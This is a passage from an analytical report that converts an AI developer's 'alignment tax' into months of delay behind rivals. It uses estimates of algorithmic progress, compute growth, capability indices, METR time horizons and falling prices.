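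Ho's own best guess in 2026 was tenfold progress a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. Unlike most of the estimates behind it, Ho meant this guess to include progress in the later stages of training, for which public data on compute are scarce. Epoch AI's newsletter also gives a reason to doubt the guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would mean a gain of nearly a million times, yet their designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data explain much of the gap.

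Steven Byrnes, a sceptic who admits to having no experience training language models, argues for a lower rate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, not counting better data or the *Transformer*, the neural network design behind today's language models. One example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, seven years later, at one six-hundredth of the cost. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and engineering for 2.5. Without the hardware, the gain is a hundredfold over seven years, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

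*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also warns against counting the same gain twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, and Byrnes suspects that this includes gains that should count as compute growth. Suppose a company adds so many chips that its training runs use only 40 percent of the chips' capacity, down from 60 percent, and its engineers then bring use back up to 60 percent. The company may call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an estimate of compute growth based on the number of chips and a constant 60 percent use already includes it.

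### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing older networks, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but testing the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with published estimates added for things they had not tested, the total was below 100-fold.

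Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. Before the Transformer, researchers used networks called LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach modest performance and 29 times less to reach higher performance. Extrapolating this trend to the much larger runs of 2023 gives a gain of 352 times for early Transformers. Training on more data relative to a model's size, a later change, gives a further gain of 3.7 times and also matters more in larger runs.

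Together these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That progress was a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. An earlier version of the calculation gave 2.23 times a year, which other work still quotes.

This matters for an alignment tax because a developer that loses training compute also loses the algorithmic gains that only larger runs bring. Suppose a developer has half its rival's compute, while compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. If the improvements work equally well at any scale of training, the developer is 3.2 months behind. If they come entirely from larger runs, it is 5.5 months behind, the same as if algorithms had not improved. If 88 percent of the improvement depends on scale, the delay is about 5.25 months.

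The 88 percent is hard to rely on because the experiments used networks with at most 29 million parameters, and the result requires extending their trends across about five powers of ten in compute. The experiments also left out improvements in data and in the later stages of training. In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published a test in which researchers combined training methods and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. When the researchers changed both together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year. But these models were small too, and data quality may matter less for larger ones.

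Progress has not slowed sharply since Grok 4, even though the largest training runs have stayed about the same size. This is further evidence against the idea that nearly all progress depends on scale. Epoch AI noted in its newsletter in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thought better data was the more likely explanation.

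### Catching up and pushing the frontier

All these estimates measure how much compute a given capability takes, but that amount depends on whether anyone has already reached the capability. *Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. *Frontier progress* is the gain in efficiency available to a developer trying to do something new. Catching up is usually easier because the follower knows the goal is possible and can copy from those ahead, for instance by training on a stronger model's answers (*distillation*). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation alone can't take a developer past the best model available to learn from.

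Aaron Scher estimated the catch-up rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by capability and, for each group, drew a line through the models that took the least compute to train. A weighted average of the slopes was about 60× per year, and the median was 16×. After considering other evidence, Scher expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

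One critic objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so any later model looks efficient by comparison. When Scher recalculated without the two models, the average fell to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16, and the critic agreed that the two models were not the main cause. Estimates for single capability levels still ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, so the average is not very reliable. Newer models may also have trained more directly for the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more when they answer. Even so, the critic's own forecast for matching one DeepSeek model a year later implied that the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 13.

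An estimate based on Anthropic's disclosure also depends on the starting point. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute and came out at most 17 months after it, which implies algorithmic progress of at least 3x a year. But if Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently, part of that gain reflects a difference between the two companies rather than progress over time.

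The rate to use for a careful developer's rival depends on who is ahead. If the careful developer leads, its rival can catch up at the faster rate. Suppose the rival has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for its current model, and never gets any more. If algorithms improve threefold a year, matching that model would take the rival 25 months. At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, it would take nine. A developer planning to use its lead for safety work should therefore expect the lead to shrink faster than it would at the frontier rate. Once the rival catches up, it has nothing left to copy and progresses at the frontier rate.

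If the careful developer is behind, it can copy too, and its delay will be shorter than the frontier rate implies. The frontier rate is the right one for converting a tax when two developers are nearly level and mostly make their own discoveries.

### Three settings

In all these settings, compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, but the rate at which algorithms improve at the frontier differs. The doubling time in the last column is also the delay for a developer with half its rival's compute.

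| Setting | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 4.5× | not counted | 4.5× | 1.50 | 5.5 months |
| Modest algorithmic progress | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | 2.60 | 3.2 months |
| Fast algorithmic progress | 4.5× | 10× | 45× | 3.81 | 2.2 months |

The *compute only* setting suits a tax that slows algorithms in proportion to compute, for instance by cutting experiments as well as training runs. It would also be right if nearly all algorithmic gains came from larger runs. It uses only the growth rate of compute, which is much better measured than algorithmic progress, at least up to mid-2025. It gives the longest delays, so it is a good starting point for a developer that wants to avoid underestimating the delay.

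The *modest* setting suits a tax that takes compute from training runs but not from research. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is close to the 2024 estimate of 2.8 and a little below Amodei's guess of four. The small-scale experiments give lower figures, between 1.6 and 2.1, but they leave out the later stages of training, and one also leaves out data. The setting also gives about the right total if algorithms improve more than threefold a year while training runs grow less than 4.5-fold. With tenfold algorithmic progress and no growth in training runs, g would be 2.30.

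The *fast* setting uses Ho's best guess. The sixfold and ninefold estimates in the Rosetta Stone paper give it some support, as does the continued improvement of models whose training runs have hardly grown. But the same evidence counts against also assuming the full 4.5-fold growth in compute, so the fast setting is most useful as a lower limit on the delay from a given loss of compute.

Algorithmic progress is a much larger source of uncertainty than compute growth. Raising compute growth from 4x to 5x a year shortens the compute-only delay by about 14 percent. Raising algorithmic progress from 2x to 50x a year, the two ends of Ho's range, shortens the delay caused by having half the compute from 3.8 months to 1.5.

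An error in the growth rate for algorithms would show up in the compute needed to repeat old results. After a year, a leading developer should need a third of the original compute to match its own earlier model in the modest setting, and a tenth in the fast one. Comparing a developer with itself avoids the problem with Grok 4, but outsiders can make the comparison only if the company publishes its training compute.

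An error in the rate for compute should be easier to see. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.5 times a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 10^28 FLOP by July 2027. If it has reached only 10^27 by then, it will have grown just 1.4 times a year. At that rate, without algorithmic progress, a developer with half its rival's compute would be 24 months behind instead of 5.5.

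## Converting a tax on compute into months

Suppose two developers have equal compute budgets that grow at the rate g. One always gives a share s to safety and the other gives nothing, so the careful developer has 1 − s times as much compute for capability as its rival. In d years its compute grows by a factor of e^(gd). It therefore reaches the rival's present level when (1 − s) × e^(gd) = 1. Taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

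d = −ln(1 − s) / g

For a 20 percent share, −ln(0.8) is 0.223. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, g is 1.50 and the delay is 0.148 years, or 1.8 months. If the tax is stated as an overhead t, the formula becomes d = ln(1 + t) / g, so a 25 percent overhead also gives 1.8 months.

The table gives the delay in the compute-only and modest settings, where growth is 4.5-fold and 13.5-fold a year.

| Safety share | Equivalent overhead | Compute-only delay | Delay with modest algorithmic progress |
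|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 months (2 days) | 0.05 months (1 day) |
| 10% | 11% | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 20% | 25% | 1.8 months | 1.0 months |
| 50% | 100% | 5.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 90% | 900% | 18.4 months | 10.6 months |
| 99% | 9,900% | 36.7 months | 21.2 months |

For shares of compute up to about 20 percent, each percentage point adds roughly two and a half days of delay if only compute is growing, or a day and a half with modest algorithmic progress as well. Each point adds much more delay when the share is large. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds as much delay as going from zero to 90, because each step cuts the developer's remaining compute by a factor of ten.

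If the rival also does safety work, the gap between the two developers is the difference between their delays. The earlier pair of developers, with shares of 20 and 5 percent, have delays of 1.8 and 0.4 months, so the first is 1.4 months behind the second. The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic used for safety work in July 2026 would put it 15 days behind a rival with equal resources that did no safety work, or 9 days with modest algorithmic progress.

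If a developer's research compute grows only threefold a year, every compute-only delay is 37 percent longer, and using 20 percent of that compute for alignment causes a delay of 2.4 months.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) derives the same relation by starting with a delay and finding the equivalent cut in compute. In its model, a laboratory waits some months before it starts developing more capable AI, while its stock of chips keeps growing. It can then follow its original schedule, shifted by the length of the wait, with a smaller share of its compute. If compute doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late needs an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The formula converts this 75 percent cut in the research share into 12 months at the same growth rate.

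Gan's result holds even if doubling compute doesn't double the speed of research, and even if better models speed up research. But it requires that the laboratory's progress depend only on its own compute and models. The table gives two delays, and which one applies depends on whether this assumption is true.

### When a developer makes its own algorithmic progress

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which a developer's algorithms come from its own experiments. It has two equations:

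Y = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and E is the compute used for experiments. A is the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into capability. The exponent λ sets how much faster algorithms improve when a developer runs more experiments, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

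If compute for experiments, E, grows at a steady rate, then in the long run A grows at λ/β times that rate. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 4.5 = 1.10/1.50, or 0.73.

The second equation comes from economics. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses it to describe an economy in which a fixed fraction of people do research. A larger fraction gives the economy more ideas at any date, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, which depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. A constant safety share works the same way. The developer has worse algorithms than it would without the safety share, but they still improve as fast as its rival's.

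Whitfill and colleagues don't apply their model to a safety share, but the delay can be derived from their equations:

1. A share s taken from both experiments and training leaves 1 − s times as much of each.
2. In the long run, A is proportional to E^(λ/β), so algorithmic efficiency falls to (1 − s)^(λ/β) of what it would have been.
3. Effective compute, A × C, therefore falls to (1 − s)^(1 + λ/β).
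4. Effective compute also grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as compute does. Dividing the loss by this growth rate cancels the factor 1 + λ/β and leaves −ln(1 − s)/g, where g is the growth rate of compute alone.

The result is the compute-only delay, which is the same for any value of λ/β. A developer in this position therefore doesn't need to know the rate of algorithmic improvement, the least certain number in the conversion.

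At a 50 percent share, the careful developer's training compute falls to 0.50 of its rival's and its algorithmic efficiency to 0.60, so its effective compute falls to 0.30. At 13.5-fold growth a year, making up that shortfall takes 5.5 months, so the careful developer makes all the same discoveries as its rival 5.5 months later. Smaller training runs account for 3.2 months of the delay, and having run fewer experiments accounts for the other 2.3.

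### Taking the compute from experiments or from final runs

The derivation assumes that safety reduces the compute for experiments and for final training runs by the same percentage. A developer could instead take all the compute for safety from experiments. This can make a large difference because final runs use only a small share of the total (Denain and Wu estimate 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024).

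Suppose a developer with that split gives 5 percent of its research compute to safety. If all of it comes from final runs, those runs shrink by more than half and the delay is 3.4 months. If all of it comes from experiments, the experiments shrink by 5.5 percent and the model gives a delay of 6 days. Cutting both by 5 percent gives a delay of 12 days.

Six days is probably too low. With λ/β at 0.73, a developer in the model would maximize its long-run effective compute by giving about 58 percent of its research compute to final runs, but OpenAI gave them about 10 percent. Either OpenAI was very far from the best split or, as seems more likely, experiments contribute more than the equation implies. Denain and Wu's "experiments" include making synthetic training data, which improves an AI model directly. If OpenAI had the split about right, the last unit of compute contributed the same amount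 in either use. A small tax would then cause a delay of about 12 days wherever the developer took the compute from.

### When progress comes from the rest of the field

Developers also learn from one another, as countries do. Jones warns against applying the ideas model to single countries because Luxembourg and Singapore don't grow only from their own researchers' ideas. If a developer could get all its algorithms from papers, former employees of other companies and rivals' published models, a safety share would reduce only its training compute. Its algorithms would still improve threefold a year, and the shorter delay in the table would apply.

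Most developers are probably in between. If half of algorithmic progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from outside, a 50 percent share would delay a developer by 4.4 months and a 20 percent share by 1.4 months.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared progress from the advantages of particular companies. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, to training compute, release period and developer. Between the first period and the last, progress common to all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so compute became roughly 3.4 times as effective each year, close to the threefold rate in the table.

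Shared progress in this sense doesn't necessarily support the shorter delay. The statistics would look the same if every company found similar improvements at about the same time through its own experiments, and in that case a company that cut its experiments would fall behind.

Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between companies. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. If methods spread freely and immediately, such gaps should be small. But the gaps are hard to interpret, because efficiency varied almost as much within companies. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

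Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, but their choice of starting model makes compute look more important than it was. Their comparison runs from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to GPT-4.5, which by their figures used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that increase would take more than five years, but the whole data set covers two and a half. If algorithms mattered as little as the estimate implies, the two delays in the table would be so close that it would hardly matter which applied.

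The effect of a compute tax also depends on the developer's position in the race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows. The follower starts six months behind, and at that point 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a 20 percent cut in compute slows a developer's own research by about 11 percent. The follower's own research supplies only 19 percent of its progress, so its overall progress slows by 2 percent.

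The 81 percent comes from a model, not a measurement. Gan chose the model's parameters to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower would take a year to catch a leader that stopped. The model also makes catching up easier than it would be for a real company, because absorbing the leader's knowledge takes no compute. A real company that learns a rival's method still has to train an AI model with it. As the gap closes, there is less to absorb, and the follower depends more on its own experiments.

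Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers can skip experiments. A company that copies what works should be able to spend more of its research compute on final runs, and MiniMax did spend a larger share on them than OpenAI. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai, another follower, spent about the same share as OpenAI, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

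The compute-only delay is therefore the better estimate for a leader, and the shorter delay is better for a company that mostly follows. A developer can check which applies by comparing its algorithms with a rival's. If its algorithmic progress depends on its own experiments, a 20 percent tax on its compute should eventually leave it needing about 18 percent more training compute than its rival to reach the same capability. If its progress doesn't depend on them, it should need no more than its rival.

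The estimated delay needs a further correction when the tax takes a very large share of compute. A developer that gave up 99 percent of its compute would fall so far behind that it could copy nearly everything. At Scher's estimate of 20-fold catch-up progress a year, its delay would be about 12 months, rather than the 21 or 37 in the table.

### How quickly the lag builds up

All the delays so far apply to a developer that has been subject to the tax for a long time. A developer that becomes subject to it today still has the algorithms it found with its full budget, so part of the lag takes time to appear.

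Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment "on the order of months". The speed depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. If β is 1 and λ is 0.73, the half-life is about 7.6 months. With these values, if a developer moves half its research compute to safety, its next model will be as good as one its rival could have trained 3.2 months earlier. This initial lag comes only from the smaller training run. The lag grows to 4.6 months after one year and 5.2 after two, and approaches 5.5.

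In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the lag starts from zero because all capability builds up gradually through research. Compute in this model grows fourfold a year, so the formula gives a six-month delay from halving it. But halving research compute at the start delays a milestone due in month 18 by only 4.1 months, to month 22.1. Gan's equation gives a delay of 2.0 months for a milestone six months away and 5.4 months for one three years away.

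For a new tax, the formula gives an upper limit that the lag approaches over two or three years. A developer that starts devoting a large share of its compute to safety and sees little delay in the first six months can't conclude that the delay will stay small. The lag also lasts for a while after the tax ends, because the developer must make up for the experiments it missed.

### A constant share or slower growth

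A tax that slows growth causes a lag that keeps rising. Suppose a developer progresses 10 percent more slowly than its rival. After three years it has made the progress that its rival made in 2.7 years, so it is 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, behind. After ten years it is a year behind. A tax that takes a constant 10 percent share of compute, by contrast, causes a lag that settles and never exceeds about 0.8 months.

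To compare the two, we can calculate what rising share of compute would slow growth by 10 percent. If the budget grows 4.5-fold a year, the safety share would have to rise from zero to 14 percent after one year, 26 percent after two and 36 percent after three. The formula converts a 36 percent share into a lag of 3.6 months, the same answer as before. If the share then stayed at 36 percent, the lag would stay at 3.6 months.

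If safety work takes a fixed amount of compute, the delay shrinks over time instead. Using 10 units out of a budget of 100 causes a compute-only delay of 0.8 months. A year later the budget is 450 units, and using the same 10 units causes a delay of five days.

The two kinds of tax are easy to confuse because people say of both that safety "costs 10 percent". Measuring the lag at two dates a year apart would reveal the mistake. The second lag should be 1.2 months longer if safety slows progress by 10 percent, but the same as the first if safety takes a constant share of compute and the initial build-up is over.

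Whitfill and colleagues studied slower compute growth on a much larger scale. Their equations imply that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's. For their projection, they reconstructed OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate OpenAI forecast for 2029 to 2030.

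The projected delay from 2029 to 2033 is for AI that completes one-month tasks half the time. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after growth has slowed. The projection depends on spending plans from 2025, and the paper acknowledges that it is mainly an illustration. Its four-year delay is longer than any in the table for a constant safety share, even a share of 99 percent.

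The projection, unlike the conversion formula, assumes that each further doubling of compute will lengthen the time horizon by the same factor. When Whitfill and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models, the line relating compute to time horizon flattened at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. After adjusting for this, a single slope explained about 95 percent of the variation within the model families, up from 91 percent.

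That figure makes the measurements look stronger than they are. Whitfill and colleagues had only 30 data points. They inferred most time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' time horizons less carefully than METR normally does.

If the line does bend, slower growth causes a longer delay. In a curved version of the projection, which fitted slightly better, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. The delay from a tax that takes a constant share of compute would stay the same, because the careful developer would follow the same curve as its rival, a fixed number of months later.

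### Researchers' time

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, moving researchers from capability work to safety would cause no delay. They chose it partly for simplicity. It also rules out AI that speeds up its own development without more chips, a possibility discussed in a later section.

An appendix to the paper adds researchers to the second equation. The input to research becomes E^(1 − α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is the weight of their labour. With α at 0.67, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

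The appendix seems to have swapped the weights for compute and labour. It takes the figure of 0.67 from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives that weight to compute and leaves 0.33 for labour. Ho and Whitfill based it on OpenAI's 2024 budget, where compute made up between 59 and 75 percent of research spending. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should roughly match its contribution. Correcting the weights hardly affects the forecast, since halving compute growth would then slow progress by 47 or 48 percent, but it halves the slowdown from moving staff.

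With the corrected weight and the other values in the appendix, the model gives these delays for a developer whose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and whose staff grows 1.6-fold:

| What the developer moves to safety | Long-run delay |
|---|---|
| 20% of researchers, no compute | 0.3 months (10 days) |
| 50% of researchers, no compute | 1.0 months |
| 20% of research compute, no researchers | 1.7 months |
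| 20% of both | 2.0 months |

With the appendix's own weight, moving a fifth of the researchers would cost about three weeks instead of ten days.

Putting the growth rate of staff into the formula overstates the delay. If its staff grows 1.6-fold a year, a developer needs 5.7 months to replace a fifth of its researchers, but it falls less than 5.7 months behind in capability because most of its progress comes from compute, which it still has.

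The model also assumes that a developer can partly make up for missing researchers with more compute, but the evidence for this is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well compute and labour can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They replace each other easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in the version that allows for the need to run experiments at the scale of frontier models.

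If researchers and chips can't replace each other, the delay depends on which is scarcer. A laboratory where researchers queue for chips could move a fifth of its researchers to safety with almost no delay. If chips stand idle because too few people are designing experiments, the same move could cause a longer delay than the table suggests. The developer should be able to tell which case it is in soon after moving the staff, by checking whether the queue for chips gets shorter or chips start to stand idle.

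### When training runs come in lumps

Final training runs are large, separate projects, so a small compute tax on one can cause no delay or a long one. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a developer can reduce compute by any percentage.

Suppose a developer can start a large run on its main cluster only every 90 days, and each run takes 80 days with all the chips. If safety work takes 10 percent of the chips, the run takes 89 days and the next one still starts on time. If safety work takes 15 percent, the run takes 94 days and overruns the next start date. The next run may then have to wait for the following slot, almost three months later, which is a longer delay than the formula gives for a 20 percent share.

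Few developers would wait three months to finish the last four days of a run. They could instead stop on day 90 with about 4 percent less compute than planned, which is equivalent to a 6-day delay if algorithmic progress is modest. A developer is more likely to lose a whole slot when the work can't be cut short, for example if a safety test reveals a fault and part of the training has to be repeated.

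Over many runs the gains and losses roughly cancel out. If runs vary in length, so that they finish at random times between starting dates 90 days apart, a tax that adds 9 days will push about one run in ten past the next date. Each of those runs loses 90 days, so the average loss is about 9 days per run. Lumpiness therefore matters most for a developer whose lead depends on a single model, because that model may not be delayed at all or may be delayed by ten times the average.

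Final training runs also don't grow in proportion to compute budgets. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller final run to a lack of time, since a larger run would have taken longer and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model. A developer in that position has more compute than its final run uses, so it could give a modest share to safety without shrinking that run. The share would most likely come from experiments instead, and taking it from them would delay later models.

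## Converting a loss of performance into months

Some safety measures take no resources from research but leave the finished model worse at certain tasks. To convert such a loss into months, a developer has to work out how long ordinary progress takes to make up the difference. "10 percent worse" is too vague for this, because it could mean a drop of ten percentage points on a test, a score that is a tenth lower, or a tenth more mistakes. Even a drop of ten percentage points can represent very different amounts of progress.

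As models improve, their scores on most tests follow an S-shaped curve. Scores rise slowly while nearly every question is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top, where only the hardest questions are left. Researchers often allow for this by converting scores into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A fall of 10 percentage points from 55 percent is a loss of 0.40 in log-odds, while the same fall from 95 percent is a loss of 1.21.

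*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the best scores rose on this scale, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the best log-odds rose by 1.0 a year. A drop from 55 to 45 percent therefore undoes 4.8 months of progress, and a drop from 95 to 85 percent undoes 14.5 months. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best log-odds rose by 2.5 a year, so the same drops undo 1.9 and 5.8 months. These rates are rough because each is based on only five to seven record-setting models.

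At the very top of the curve, a test no longer distinguishes better models from worse ones. According to Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI (2026), some tests that were meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. If safety training made a model worse at difficult problems, a saturated test would not show the loss.

### Dividing by the yearly gain on a broad index

The ECI reduces the problem of saturation because its benchmarks differ in difficulty. Ho and colleagues based the method on one equation:

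score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 known scores on 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models with scores on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have scores on both sets. Epoch AI explains that education researchers developed the approach, called item response theory, to compare students who had taken different exams. A benchmark that is far too easy for a model has little effect on the model's estimated capability, because the curve is almost flat there.

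The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a developer can divide a loss by the yearly gain:

delay in months = 12 × points lost / points gained per year

Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its slope gives the frontier's gain of 14 points a year. At that rate, a loss of 3 points is a delay of 2.6 months. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, and at that rate the same loss would be a delay of six months.

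A developer can check the answer by looking up when the frontier first reached the lower score. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. The formula puts the weaker version 2.6 months behind. But GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 seven weeks earlier, which makes the delay about 1.6 months. The two answers differ because the formula assumes steady progress, while the frontier jumps with each new release.

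The estimates for the newest models are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so a 3-point gap between two companies' models might not be real. A developer can measure its own loss more precisely by testing one model with and without the safety measure on the same benchmarks. Any errors in those benchmarks' estimated difficulty will then affect both scores in nearly the same way.

The yearly gain may also be out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), about 6 points above the line. If progress has sped up, a 3-point loss now means a delay of less than 2.6 months. But Epoch AI had changed its method a few days before (Barry, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026). The new method gives better-justified margins of error but has a weakness with perfect scores. An S-shaped curve reaches 100 percent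 only at infinite capability, so anyone fitting one has to count a perfect score as slightly less. Counting it as 99 percent gives log-odds of 4.6, and 99.9 percent gives 6.9. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that this choice affects the index. A developer should therefore take the loss and the yearly gain from the same version of the index.

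### Using the doubling time of time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50 percent.

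Because time horizons have grown exponentially, a percentage loss converts into the same delay whatever the starting length:

delay = doubling time × log₂(horizon without the tax / horizon with it)

Cutting a horizon by 20 percent, say from 100 minutes to 80, loses 0.32 of a doubling. In March 2025, METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, it published new estimates using more tasks (METR 2026).

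| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Delay from a horizon 20% shorter | Delay from a horizon 50% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 2.3 months | 7.0 months |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 2.1 months | 6.4 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 months | 4.3 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.9 months | 2.9 months |

With a doubling time of roughly four months, a 20 percent loss means a delay of 1.3 months. The rate since 2023 is probably the best choice for a current model. The rate since 2024 is more recent, but it covers a shorter period and METR gives no margin of error for it.

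The choice of tasks affects the trend too. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's earlier set of tasks and 131 with the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new tasks better overall but thinks they probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

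A change in the software that runs the tests can also look like a tax. When METR moved to a new system, it ran GPT-4o on the same tasks in both and measured a time horizon of 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 minutes in the new one. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference would convert to a delay of 2.7 months. A developer measuring a safety tax therefore has to use the same tasks and software for both versions of its model.

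Long time horizons are harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. That range covers about nine months of progress, so a developer could learn very little from a 20 percent difference between two separately tested models.

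### Pricing the compute that would restore the loss

Leike's measure of a performance tax, the extra compute that restores the old score, converts into months through falling prices. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor P each year, and the model needs k times as much compute per answer, the delay is:

delay in months = 12 × ln k / ln P

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price halves every 3.2 months. A developer whose safe model needs twice as much compute per answer would have to wait 3.2 months to offer today's performance at today's price. A 30 percent overhead, as in the earlier example of taking the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks, causes a delay of 1.2 months.

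Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it.

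Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The estimates in *The Price of Progress* are lower, mostly 5- to 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues counted all the text a model generates to answer a question, including its reasoning, whereas the earlier analysis used the price of a fixed amount of text. On GPQA Diamond, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

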